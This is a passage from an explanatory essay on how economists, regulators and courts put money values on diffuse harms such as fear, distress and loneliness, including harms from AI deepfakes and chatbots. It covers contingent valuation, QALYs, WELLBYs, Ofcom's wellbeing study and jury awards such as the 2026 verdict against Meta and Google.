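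Another objection is that people promise more than they would actually pay. Arrow and colleagues discuss an experiment about keeping enough water in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. Researchers asked one group whether they would contribute to a fund for this and asked another group for real money. More people agreed when the request was hypothetical, but those who agreed offered about as much as those who really paid. In a study of strawberries, people's survey answers overstated how many they would buy at each price, sometimes by as much as 50%. If such errors were predictable, analysts could reduce survey values to correct for them. Arrow and colleagues thought researchers needed many more experiments to find out whether the errors are predictable.

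Economists still disagree about the method. In 2012, one journal published both an article by Carson calling it a practical alternative when prices are not available and one by Jerry Hausman subtitled "From Dubious to Hopeless". *Contemporary guidance for stated preference studies* draws on two decades of research since the panel, extends the advice to human health, and covers choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in price and several other features. A careful survey seems able to show whether people would pay around $1 or around $100 towards a programme, but it is a much weaker guide to the value of protecting each bird or each potential victim of a deepfake.

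### Pricing a day of fear

One way to reduce the scope problem is to ask people to value a single unit of harm and have the analyst multiply by the number of units. In *Fear Assessment*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2004) proposed doing this for fear. He observed that US agencies routinely counted deaths, illnesses and injuries but almost never counted fear, even though they regulated toxic waste, food additives and other things that frighten people. He also found it odd that economists had written so much about the price of wilderness and good visibility but almost nothing about the price of anxiety.

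Agencies already had a way of valuing minor symptoms such as headaches, coughs and nausea. They predicted how many days of each symptom a rule would prevent and multiplied the number by a standard price per day. Adler proposed the same for fear:

*benefit = (fear-days without the rule − fear-days with the rule) × price per fear-day*

Researchers would use contingent-valuation interviews to estimate how much avoiding a day of fear is worth to people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 million students each spend an average of three days a year afraid that a classmate will make a sexual deepfake of them, and that a fast removal service would reduce this to two. The service would prevent 2 million days of fear a year. At $30 per day, the benefit would be $60 million a year. The same calculation could value days of loneliness or humiliation.

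Asking people to value one fear-day has a clear advantage over asking them to value the whole programme, because respondents know what a frightening day is like but few can picture 2 million of them. An agency could also use one price for many hazards, so a day of fear would count the same whether a chatbot or a waste dump caused it. But scope insensitivity could return on a smaller scale if people would pay about as much to avoid one fear-day as to avoid ten. Someone would still have to find out how many fear-days a rule would prevent, and multiplying that number by the price would give a total that would not show how the fear is distributed.

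Fear also depends on what people have heard. If fear itself makes life worse, as Adler assumes, a day spent afraid of an imaginary danger is as bad as a day spent afraid of a real one. A newspaper could then strengthen the case for regulating a harmless product by frightening its readers. But the agency can count the fear without having to ban the product, because accurate information might remove the fear at lower cost.

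### What other people would pay on principle

Some people would pay to prevent a harm simply because they think it is wrong. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argue that regulators should count this willingness to pay. In their example, a man is distressed to hear that fishing nets kill dolphins. His distress is a loss of wellbeing, and they think his willingness to pay is the best available measure of it. The harm to the dolphins is separate and would be just as bad if nobody cared about them, so a regulator who measures only the man's distress misses part of the harm.

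The US Department of Justice used a contingent valuation study when it wrote rules to reduce rape in prisons. In the study, people in one region of the country valued the prevention of a rape at about $310,000. The respondents were not prisoners, and the question was not about prisons. The department considered whether people would pay less to protect prisoners but refused to lower the figure on that assumption. Posner and Sunstein defend the department's view that a prisoner's rape also harms people outside the prison who care about it, though they do not claim that $310,000 is accurate.

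Posner and Sunstein's argument covers people who would suffer if others violated their moral commitments, but not those who would pay purely on principle and feel no worse either way. Surveys cannot easily separate the two groups, because both may vote for the same tax at the same price. Posner and Sunstein suspect that most people who would pay do feel a loss, but a yes vote doesn't show whether a particular respondent does.

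They would also ignore willingness to pay that comes from a factual mistake. If someone wants labels on genetically modified food because they wrongly think it is unsafe, the government should correct the mistake instead of counting what they would pay for the labels. This is hard to reconcile with Adler's premise, since mistaken fears are still unpleasant. An analyst can combine the two views by counting the distress and then choosing the cheapest way to relieve it.

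Analysts must also decide which moral commitments should count. Some people would pay to ban same-sex marriage, alcohol or religious practices that offend them. Posner and Sunstein exclude commitments that conflict with the constitution or with statutes. They add that anyone who accepts the liberal principle that government should interfere only to prevent harm to others can limit the method to cases that involve such harm. Sexual deepfakes clearly involve harm to others, but an adult's romance with a chatbot might not, even if some strangers would pay a lot to stop it.

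Surveys usually ask about one good cause at a time, so the answers may be far higher than people would give if they considered all the causes together. An average answer of $5 a year for each of 1,000 regulations would add up to $5,000 a year per person. Posner and Sunstein compare this with a median household income of about $56,000 and a median charitable donation of about $2,520. Donations are not a reliable check on survey answers, because people may hold back unless they know that others will contribute too, a problem that a tax solves.

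Some critics would consider moral commitments separately from the total. This avoids doubtful numbers, but it doesn't help an agency decide how strict a rule should be. Posner and Sunstein ask what the agency should do if a slightly more effective rule costs $50 billion instead of $5 billion, and find that the critics have no satisfactory answer.

### A sample question about deepfakes

A survey about sexual deepfakes might end with a question like this one, in which all the figures are invented:

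> Some people use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Officials expect this to happen to 100,000 people in this country next year. A proposed national unit would remove such images and act against the services that make them. Experts expect the unit to halve the number of victims next year. To fund it, every household would pay a one-time extra tax of $20. The unit will go ahead only if a majority votes for it. Paying this tax would leave you with less to spend on other things, including other good causes. Would you vote for or against the unit?

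Other respondents would see the same question with a tax of $5, $50 or $100. Several known biases would affect the result:

| What respondents may do | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Remember that no bill will arrive | Too many yes votes |
| Enjoy supporting a decent cause | Too many yes votes, whatever the unit achieves |
| Forget the other causes they would like to support | Too many yes votes |
| Think of online abuse in general | Too many yes votes |
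| Hear "halve" as "do something about" | Similar support for a much smaller reduction |
| Doubt that the unit would work | Too many no votes |
| Believe that AI companies should pay | No votes from people who care about the harm |
| Object to putting a price on humiliation | Refusals, or no votes from people who care about the harm |

The question also asks for WTP, which for the victims themselves would probably be far below WTA.

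Researchers can reduce some of these biases. *Measuring the Immeasurable*, a textbook chapter by Chaiechi, recommends warning respondents in advance that people taking such surveys tend to overstate what they would pay, and asking them afterwards how certain they are of their answers. Researchers can also vary the wording for part of the sample to see whether the result changes.

Follow-up questions can identify protest votes, but the analyst still has to decide how to treat them. Suppose 40% of respondents vote for the $20 tax, and a quarter of the others say they voted no only because they think AI companies should pay. Support is 40% if the analyst counts these protesters as ordinary no votes, 47% if the analyst leaves them out, and 55% if the analyst counts them as yes votes on the assumption that they would pay if they had to. This choice can therefore determine whether a majority supports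 the tax.

Scope insensitivity is harder to correct. Suppose the average household would pay $20 for the unit, which would prevent 50,000 cases. Across 100 million households, that is $2 billion, or $40,000 per case. If a second sample would also pay $20 for a unit that prevents only 5,000 cases, the same calculation gives $400,000 per case. Researchers should always include a second sample like this, because without it they couldn't tell that the $40,000 depended on the number of cases they happened to mention.

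## Health years and wellbeing years

Health economists avoid part of the scope problem the way Adler proposed for fear. They price one unit of harm, and the analyst multiplies that price by the number of units. Their units cover many more kinds of harm than a fear-day does. Health economists first measure how much worse a harm makes a year of someone's life, without mentioning money, and then apply the same price per year to every harm.

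UK officials measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and life satisfaction in wellbeing years (WELLBYs).

### How a state of health gets a weight

A QALY is one year in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one, which economists call a weight. Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0. Researchers find the weights in between by asking people to make hypothetical choices.

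In a standard gamble, someone imagines living with a condition such as constant moderate anxiety. They can keep the condition or take a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. The researcher varies the odds until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens when the treatment has a 90% chance of success, the weight is

*0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9*

A time trade-off replaces the risk with a shorter life. If someone considers nine years in full health as good as ten years with anxiety, the weight is again 9/10, or 0.9.

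Both tasks work badly for mild harms. Someone who would not risk death or give up a week of life to avoid an embarrassment gives it a weight of 1. The embarrassment then counts as no harm, even if the same person would pay £50 to avoid it.

Researchers can't put every patient through these choices, so they use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version offers five answers for each, from no problems to extreme problems, which allows 3,125 combinations. Anxiety and depression share the only item on mood. As ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains, researchers write the answers as a five-digit profile and subtract an amount from 1 for each problem. Someone who is moderately anxious but otherwise well has the profile 11113.

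The amounts to subtract come from interviews with the public. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports 1,200 interviews in which UK adults made time trade-offs for 102 of the possible states, and uses a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. Anxiety and depression count for more, relative to other problems, than in the older UK weights from the early 1990s. In *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service, proposed adopting the new weights.

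It is unclear whether the new weights count distress more heavily. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* suggests that mental health treatments may benefit. But when researchers recalculated 39 past decisions for NICE, the median cost per QALY rose by 59% for non-cancer medicines that improve quality of life without extending life. These medicines treated conditions such as migraine and psoriasis, and none treated a mental illness. Anxiety may now matter more relative to other problems, even though most problems, perhaps including anxiety, lower the score by less than before.

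### What three months of anxiety costs

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a QALY at £70,158 in 2019 prices. The figure comes from surveys of what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. So the monetary value of a QALY still depends on stated preferences, but analysts don't need to ask people for a new price for each harm.

Suppose that moderate anxiety lowers a healthy person's weight by 0.1 (an assumed figure) and lasts three months:

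*0.1 × 0.25 × £70,158 = £1,754*

NICE would value the same anxiety much lower, at £625 to £875, because the government has told it to judge new treatments against a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The threshold limits what a tax-funded health service will spend to gain a QALY, while the Treasury's figure estimates what health is worth to the people who have it. The Treasury's figure seems better for judging a product that makes people anxious.

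The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, prices the emotional harm of crime in the same way:

*cost per offence = chance of harm × loss of quality × duration × value of a QALY*

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of the victims of some offence suffer the three months of anxiety described above. Another 10% become depressed for a year, which lowers their weight by 0.3. The rest suffer neither. The average cost per offence is

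*(0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 1) × £70,158 = £2,806*

The £2,806 figure is an average across all victims. Anxious victims lose £1,754 each, depressed victims lose about £21,000 each, and half lose nothing. The average is suitable for judging a policy that would prevent thousands of offences, but a court could not use it to compensate one person. Three-quarters of it comes from the 10% who become depressed, so a survey that missed a few of them would badly understate the total.

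The formula starts with a victim, so it also leaves out the fear of people who never become victims. Adler wanted agencies to count that fear in fear-days.

### A price for a point of life satisfaction

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 UK adults to rate the lives of several imaginary people. One loves their job, spends a lot of time with family and friends, and plays sport almost every day. Another finds work a little dull and wishes for a stronger connection with family and friends. Both are healthy and so could have a QALY weight of 1, but hardly anyone would call their lives equally good.

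The WELLBY can register this difference. It is a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year, the same unit as the point-year in the opening chatbot example. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people to answer the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" on a scale from 0 to 10. To estimate the effect of a particular event, analysts compare the scores of people who did and didn't experience it, rather than asking people how much it changed their score.

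HM Treasury recommends a value of £13,000 per WELLBY, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. The £13,000 figure is equivalent to £15,920 in 2024 prices. In June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance behind these figures. In reply, she cited the 2021 version and a new edition of the government's general manual (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

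The lower bound converts QALYs into points of life satisfaction. People with no health problems give their lives an average score of about 8. The Treasury then needed the score at which life seems no better than death, since that corresponds to a QALY weight of 0. A small UK study put it at about 2. The Treasury's analysts thought this too high, because far more people report a score of 2 or less than take their own lives, so they assumed a score of 1. One QALY is then worth seven points:

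*£70,158 / (8 − 1) = £10,023*

With the study's answer of 2, the result would have been £11,693.

The upper bound comes from the relationship between income and life satisfaction. Research by the economist Daniel Fujiwara found that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. After conversion to the 0–10 scale, the coefficient is 1.96. An extra pound therefore raises the satisfaction of someone earning *M* pounds by *1.96/M* points, and at that rate one point costs *M/1.96*. For average earnings of £30,673, this gives

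*£30,673 / 1.96 = £15,649*

The Treasury rounded the two results to £10,000 and £16,000 and took the midpoint. Neither derivation justifies choosing the midpoint, but the two figures are close compared with the range of prices that contingent valuation can produce for one bird.

A further complication is that the upper method prices a point as the sum of many tiny changes. A person who loses a whole point at once needs more than £15,649 to make up for it, because each extra pound adds less satisfaction than the one before. The Treasury's formulas for large changes give two answers for someone on average earnings who loses one point for a year:

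*compensation for bearing the loss = £30,673 × (e^(1/1.96) − 1) ≈ £20,400*

*payment to avoid the loss = £30,673 × (1 − e^(−1/1.96)) ≈ £12,300*

These are again willingness to accept and willingness to pay, and here they differ only because of how income affects satisfaction. The Treasury generally prefers the compensation figure because it holds that people have a right to their existing situation. It suggests using this figure to test the high end of the range when someone loses more than about half a point.

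### Mild loneliness and distrust

Much of the diffuse harm from AI systems may never amount to an illness. QALYs can still capture some of it, since a person can tick "slightly anxious or depressed" on the EQ-5D questionnaire without a diagnosis. But the questionnaire has no item for loneliness, humiliation or loss of trust, so it captures these harms only if they affect a person's answers to other items.

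The two measures can differ widely on loneliness. In HM Treasury's illustrative figures, people who are "hardly ever" lonely score 0.7 points higher on life satisfaction than people who are "occasionally" lonely. At £13,000 per point, that difference is worth £9,100 a year. At seven points to a QALY, it equals 0.1 QALYs, the same as the drop in weight assumed above for moderate anxiety. However, a lonely person who reports no problems on the EQ-5D has lost no QALYs.

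The £9,100 figure is much less certain than it looks. The Treasury describes the causality as unclear, because dissatisfaction with life may make people lonely. Treating the 0.7 points as the effect of a product that makes its users lonelier would therefore probably overstate the harm.

Distrust is harder to measure. The Treasury lists trust in institutions as an influence on wellbeing, but people could lose much of their trust in recordings or the news without feeling noticeably less satisfied with their lives. If convincing fakes make everyone less trusting at the same time, researchers also have no unaffected group for comparison.

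An analyst can use both units in one calculation as long as they don't count the same harm twice. Anxiety lowers life satisfaction, so adding its QALY loss to its WELLBY loss would overstate the total. The Treasury recommends QALYs where there is direct evidence of effects on health. The loneliness estimate avoids some of the overlap because the researchers adjusted for differences in health.

### Wellbeing years for children

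Neither health years nor wellbeing years work well for young children. NICE notes that the five-answer EQ-5D and its weights are meant for adults. Researchers have not validated the life-satisfaction question for children under 10, who make up about 11% of the UK population. *How do you measure a child's wellbeing?* (Bahl, 2025) describes a proposal by London School of Economics researcher Isaac Parkes to fill this gap with a child wellbeing year, or C-WELLBY.

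Children over 10 would answer the usual life satisfaction question. For younger children, researchers would find a measure that reliably predicts wellbeing, such as a happiness question or an assessment of behaviour, and convert changes in it into equivalent points of life satisfaction. A C-WELLBY would have the same value as an adult's WELLBY, £15,920 in 2024 prices, because government guidance already gives units of health and wellbeing the same value at all ages. For infants and pre-school children, Parkes accepts that health measures may be the only option.

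Setting equal prices is sensible because a six-year-old has no income to pay with. The conversion is more doubtful, because researchers can check it only among people old enough to answer both sets of questions and must assume that it also holds for younger children. An adult who fills in the behaviour assessment may also miss distress that the child hides.

### Replacing willingness to pay

The Treasury uses wellbeing data to set prices within an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The American legal scholars John Bronsteen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur went further in 2013, arguing that officials should replace willingness to pay with direct measures of wellbeing, a method they call well-being analysis. How much someone will pay for something depends on how rich they are and how they expect it to make them feel, and psychologists have found that such predictions are often wrong.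 Under their proposal, officials would estimate how a rule changes the quality of people's experience, including the effects of higher prices and lost jobs, and compare the gains with the losses in units of wellbeing.

The Facebook experiments support part of this argument. A regulator would count Facebook's effect on users as a large benefit if it relied on the $100 they wanted for leaving, but as a small harm if it relied on their reported feelings.

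People can reasonably want things that don't make them happier, such as the news they get from Facebook. Guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommend considering people's reported wellbeing alongside their health, knowledge, safety and social connections, without treating it as an overall measure.

The proposal also requires wellbeing data on effects that are easier to measure in money. If a safety rule adds 50p a month to a subscription, no survey could detect the effect on subscribers' happiness, but the total cost is easy to calculate. Bronsteen and colleagues could reply that an imprecise estimate of wellbeing is better than a precise measure of something else. That is a good reply for loneliness, where the money figures are also poor, but not for the subscription. The Treasury avoids this problem by keeping money as the common unit and using wellbeing data only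 where prices are inadequate.

Researchers have occasionally valued one harm by both methods. Anglian Water, an English water company, commissioned a study that compared the life satisfaction of customers who had suffered floods with that of customers who had not. The Treasury priced the results in WELLBYs and set them beside values from surveys of what customers would pay:

| Cost per property | Wellbeing data | Stated preferences |
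|---|---|---|
| Water flooding indoors | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage flooding indoors | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage flooding outdoors | £16,375 | £7,200 |

The wellbeing figures are all higher, by 28% to 127%. HM Treasury suggests that this is partly because the surveys asked about reducing a hypothetical risk, whereas the wellbeing data came from people who had been flooded. The study also acknowledges that flooded customers may have differed from the others in unobserved ways. The two methods still rank the three kinds of flood in the same order, and for two of the three their figures are within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

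### What a change in the score can miss

People's satisfaction often returns to its earlier level after a change such as a promotion, as MacLennan and Little (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Wellbeing Impacts of the Online Safety Act*, a study for the UK communications regulator Ofcom. If people recover from a harm, a lower total is correct, because they suffered for less time. Adaptation is a stronger objection to using reported satisfaction when people adapt by expecting less. Someone who gradually loses touch with their friends may come to accept it and report the same score as before, though most people would say they had lost something.

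MacLennan and Little reply that people adapt mainly to things they can explain and stop noticing. People don't seem to adapt to depression or unemployment, and in theory they should adapt less to cyberbullying, because victims can't understand why someone singled them out and they keep being reminded of it. The Treasury assumes that people don't adapt to loneliness but admits that it has no evidence either way. An estimate that covers several years of loneliness depends heavily on that assumption.

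People may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 6 is another's 7. If researchers randomly assign people to use or avoid a product, generous and harsh scorers should be about equally common in both groups, so the difference between the averages will be unaffected. But random assignment does not help if the product changes how people score. An app that shows its users more glamorous lives might lead them to reserve an 8 for a better life than before, even if they feel no worse from day to day.

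Answers also vary randomly. One review cited by MacLennan and Little attributes about 80% of the variation in scores to lasting features of people's lives, 10% to passing influences and 10% to noise. Another study attributes a third of the variation to the occasion or to error. Either level of variation is tolerable when scores are averaged over large groups.

A more fundamental objection is to the assumption that every point is worth the same. At £13,000 per WELLBY, a fall from 8 to 7 is valued the same as a fall from 3 to 2, and 1,000 people who each lose 0.1 points count the same as 100 people who each lose a whole point. Cooper and colleagues tested whether the public agrees by asking participants to choose between a guaranteed life and a gamble between a better life and a worse one. Participants chose both for themselves and for a society in which they did not know their own position.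 Most gave more weight to a point at the bottom of the scale than to one at the top, and they disliked inequality between people even more than risk to themselves. Their political views made no difference.

Defenders of equal points reply that people who answer on a 0–10 scale treat the steps as equal and can guess other people's scores fairly accurately. Cooper and colleagues accept that the steps may feel equal but deny that this makes them equally valuable. They seem right, because a person can agree that two falls are the same size and still prefer to prevent the one that leaves somebody miserable. Analysts could allow for this by weighting the points. If the value of a life rose with the square root of its score, for example, a fall from 3 to 2 would count 1.7 times as much as a fall from 8 to 7. But choosing a curve is another value judgment, and 300 people's answers to hypothetical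 gambles are not much evidence for any particular one.

The most serious practical problem for diffuse harms is that surveys can't detect small effects. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

*people needed in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference in averages)²*

The invented chatbot in the opening example lowered the satisfaction of 2% of its users by one point, which lowers the average by 0.02. If scores have a standard deviation of about 2, researchers would need

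*16 × (2 / 0.02)² = 160,000*

people in each group, or 320,000 in total. The Facebook experiment run with Meta, one of the largest of its kind, had about 20,000. A harm that costs users 100,000 WELLBYs, or £1.3 billion at the Treasury's price, could therefore be invisible in any study that a regulator is likely to afford. HM Treasury itself has little confidence in estimates of how minor events affect life satisfaction, and gives extra trips to the cinema as an example.

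Researchers are most likely to detect a small harm by measuring something narrower on which it may have a larger effect, for instance by using a phone app to ask people several times a day how they feel. But the Treasury has no standard method for putting a price on momentary feelings, so analysts can't yet convert these measurements into money.

### Ofcom's feasibility study

Ofcom faced most of these problems when it considered using wellbeing data to evaluate the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from certain harmful content. It commissioned MacLennan and Little's study from State of Life, a consultancy that specialises in measuring social value. Both researchers had helped to write the Treasury's wellbeing guidance, so their support for the approach is unsurprising, but they were candid about its limits.

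They reviewed more than 90 measures of children's wellbeing and recommended that Ofcom prioritize the standard life-satisfaction question for children aged 10 and over. They also suggested questions about life online, such as how happy children are with their safety there. For value-for-money calculations, they advised combining QALYs for clinical outcomes with WELLBYs for the lower-level effects of viewing harmful content.

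The main obstacle was a lack of evidence about cause and effect. Ofcom's *A feasibility study of using Wellbeing metrics to evaluate outcomes* (2024) explains that people who see harmful content tend to have lower wellbeing, but people with lower wellbeing are also more likely to come across such content. State of Life found only two surveys that measured both exposure to harmful content and wellbeing in children. One covered 25,000 children in 19 countries but not the UK, and the other used unusual wellbeing questions of unknown validity. Another government study, DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, also reports a lack of high-quality causal evidence.

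Comparing children before and after the law would not solve this, because the duties took effect in stages and some companies complied early. A randomised trial could solve it, but might leave the comparison group seeing more harmful content than the other children. MacLennan and Little thought such trials were feasible when a company is already testing ways to restrict content, but that they would be better at detecting brief changes in mood than lasting changes in satisfaction.

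Sample size was also a problem. Ofcom's survey of online experiences includes only about 1,000 children aged 13 to 17. By the rule of thumb above, a comparison of 500 children who had seen a given kind of content with 500 who had not could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.36 points or more. For comparison, one estimate the Treasury uses for the effect of unemployment on adults is 0.46 points. The law may make a large difference to a small number of vulnerable children, which an average over all children would largely hide.

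One way around this is to simulate the effect. In a hypothetical example from Ofcom, research shows that continued exposure to pornography lowers the wellbeing of 12-year-olds by one point for three years. A platform change that prevented this exposure for 1,000 of them would save 3,000 point-years, worth £39 million at £13,000 each, before discounting effects in later years. Nobody yet has the causal estimate that this calculation requires.

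In October 2024, Ofcom said it was exploring whether to add wellbeing questions to a new survey of children, and stressed that it had not settled on the method. It has since commissioned a poll, *Survey* (2025), that asked UK adults about their satisfaction, happiness and anxiety both in general and online. Ofcom could use the answers about life online to see where people are unhappy, but it could not simply multiply them by £13,000, because that price applies to satisfaction with life as a whole.

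## Jury awards and sums fixed by law

Courts have to price noneconomic harm to particular people, so population averages like the ones above are of little use to them. An analyst who wants a price for humiliation might look for one in past awards of noneconomic damages. In the United States, juries usually choose these sums, and they get very little guidance.

### How a jury reaches a figure

A standard California jury instruction states, "No fixed standard exists for deciding the amount of these noneconomic damages." Jurors have to pick a reasonable amount using the evidence and their common sense. Judges don't normally tell them what other juries awarded for similar injuries.

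One technique lawyers use to suggest an award is the per diem argument, in which they propose a price for one day of suffering and multiply it by the number of days. At $50 a day, for example, 40 years of pain comes to $730,000. California's courts allow this argument, but New Jersey's supreme court rejected it in 1958 because the daily rate has no basis in evidence. *All Anchors Are Not Created Equal* (McAuliff and Bornstein, 2010) found that mock jurors' awards depended on whether a lawyer expressed roughly the same total as an hourly rate, a monthly rate or a lump sum.

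Most US courts forbid lawyers from asking jurors how much they would want for suffering the injury themselves, a question close to asking for willingness to accept (WTA). In *Framing the Jury*, McCaffery, Kahneman and Spitzer (1995) reported that mock jurors awarded roughly twice as much when they imagined the price at which the victim would have agreed to the injury as when they imagined making the victim whole afterwards.

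The sum the lawyer requests also affects the award. In *The More You Ask For, the More You Get*, Chapman and Bornstein (1996) gave mock jurors the same case about a woman who blamed her cancer on a contraceptive pill, and varied only the amount she requested. The average award was about $1,000 when she asked for $100, about $36,000 when she asked for $20,000, about $440,000 when she asked for $5 million, and about $490,000 when she asked for $1 billion. Even the $1 billion request didn't reduce the award, though it raised the average only slightly above that for $5 million.

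If a jury's award seems far too high, the judge can order a new trial unless the plaintiff accepts a lower sum. New York courts compare an award with those in similar cases to decide whether it "deviates materially" from reasonable compensation. Some legislatures also cap awards. In 1975, California limited noneconomic damages for medical malpractice to $250,000, and the limit stayed the same until 2023, when it began to rise in steps. A cap makes the largest awards more predictable, but it does so by reducing compensation for the people with the worst injuries. It also most affects people with low earnings, such as children and pensioners, because noneconomic loss makes up most of their claims.

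### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein (1989), in *Valuing Life and Limb in Tort*, sorted almost 900 US jury awards by the severity of the injury. Severity explained only about two-fifths of the variation in the amounts. Some of the rest must reflect real differences in harm that a severity scale misses, such as a broken finger being worse for a violinist, but probably not all of it does.

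*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) offers the best explanation of the remainder. The researchers gave about 900 jury-eligible people in Texas short descriptions of companies whose products had injured someone. Some rated how outrageous the company's conduct was on a scale from 0 to 6, others rated how severely it deserved punishment on a similar scale, and others chose an amount of punitive damages, which is money meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The researchers then drew random groups of 12 from the answers and took each group's median for each case. The correlation between groups' medians was about 0.9 for both outrage and punishment but only about 0.4 for dollars.

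Their explanation is that a scale from 0 to 6 has an upper limit and dollars do not. Two jurors may both give a company 4 out of 6, but one thinks a 4 deserves $100,000 and the other thinks it deserves $10 million. They can differ this much without either misunderstanding the case, because each has had to decide how to convert anger into dollars.

Deliberation doesn't fix this. The same three researchers ran more than 500 mock juries for *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000) and found that discussion tended to raise awards. In 27% of the juries, the final award matched or exceeded the highest amount any member had favoured beforehand.

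These experiments tested awards meant to punish rather than awards for pain. Jurors who put a dollar value on pain also lack a unit of measurement, so the finding probably carries over, but the correlation of 0.4 does not measure how erratic awards for distress are. Real juries may also be more consistent than the experiments suggest. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found in 1997 that actual punitive awards rose fairly predictably with the compensatory damages in the same case, which give jurors a number to start from.

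Kahneman and colleagues' results suggest having jurors rate how bad something is and someone else convert the rating into money. The conversion would still be arbitrary, but it would be the same for everyone.

### Schedules, QALYs and prices of risk

Bovbjerg and colleagues proposed several versions of such a conversion. A legislature could publish a table of awards by severity and age, set a floor and a ceiling for each kind of injury, or give jurors sample cases with amounts attached. Saks, Hollinger and colleagues (1997) tested similar guidance on mock jurors in *Reducing Variability in Civil Jury Awards*. Examples and typical ranges made awards more consistent. A cap alone raised awards for mild injuries, apparently because jurors took the maximum as a hint about how much to award.

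England already sets awards largely by schedule. Judges decide most of them, using published guidelines that give, for instance, about £1,900 to £7,200 for less severe psychiatric harm and £67,000 to £141,000 for severe harm. For minor whiplash injuries from road accidents, ministers replaced the guidelines with a fixed tariff in 2021. An injury lasting up to three months was worth £240, plus £20 if the victim also suffered minor psychological harm. At the Treasury's price for a QALY, three months of moderate anxiety came to £1,754 in the earlier example. The tariff covers milder distress, but the gap is still wide. It exists because ministers were trying to reduce claims and insurance premiums, which shows that whoever controls a schedule can use it for purposes unrelated to how much people suffer.

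One way to make a schedule less arbitrary is to derive it from health research. Studdert, Kachalia and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Rationalizing Noneconomic Damages* that awards be based on measurements of how much an injury lowers quality of life and for how long. Karapanou and Visscher (2010) proposed a similar method for European courts, based on QALYs. Two people with the same injury would receive the same sum unless one had longer to live with it.

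Basing awards on QALYs would make them far more consistent, but they would miss the harms that QALYs miss. A person humiliated by a deepfake might report no health problem and receive nothing. Disability scholars also raise an objection. In *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*, Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007) argue that large awards for lost enjoyment of life encourage the belief that disabled people's lives are tragic, which many disabled people's own reports contradict.

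Mark Geistfeld (1995), in *Placing a Price on Pain and Suffering*, suggested using the logic of wages for dangerous work. Jurors would ask what a reasonable person would have paid beforehand to remove the risk, and then divide by the risk:

*damages = willingness to pay to remove the risk / size of the risk*

If someone would pay $300 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury, the award is $300,000. A company that expects to pay this much for each injury has a reason to spend up to $300 per customer on prevention, the same amount each customer would pay to avoid the risk.

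Kip Viscusi, a leading researcher on the value of a statistical life, accepts such figures for deterring companies but objects to using them as compensation. People buy insurance when a loss will leave them needing more money, and they rarely insure against grief. Few parents, for example, insure a child's life for anything near what they would pay to protect it. The right sum for discouraging a harm can therefore be much larger than the sum the victim would have chosen to insure for, yet a single award has to both deter and compensate. The method also depends on jurors' judgments about very small probabilities, which people find about as hard to think about as large numbers, such as 200,000 birds.

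### The $6 million verdict against Meta and Google

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to Kaley, a 20-year-old who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes her testimony that she withdrew from friends and family as she used the apps more, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. Her lawyers argued that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay made the apps addictive. By challenging the design rather than the content, they avoided Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

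| | Meta | Google (YouTube) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The jury found both companies negligent in their design and in failing to warn users of the risks. According to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, the jury also found that both had acted with malice, and jurors split 10–2 on questions about negligence.

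The $3 million in damages is not a reliable price for a young person's depression, partly because sources differ on what it covers. *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), from the US privacy group EPIC, describes the sum as damages for pain and suffering, whereas Poynter, a journalism institute, also mentions "other financial hardships".

The amount is also far above the range health economists would give. In the earlier example, a year of depression lowered someone's QALY weight by 0.3, a loss valued at about £21,000. At around $1.30 to the pound, $3 million equals the value of about 110 such years. US officials value health much more highly than the UK Treasury does, which would close part of the gap but probably not most of it.

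The lawyers' tactics also influenced the figure. Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors a jar of M&Ms in which each sweet represented a billion dollars of the companies' worth, and urged them to "talk to Meta in Meta money". They awarded less than 1% of the value of one sweet, and Lanier said he had expected more. Casady (2026) reports in The Texas Lawbook that he picked jurors likely to find the companies liable over jurors likely to award the most. He had told his team that they might win only $250,000.

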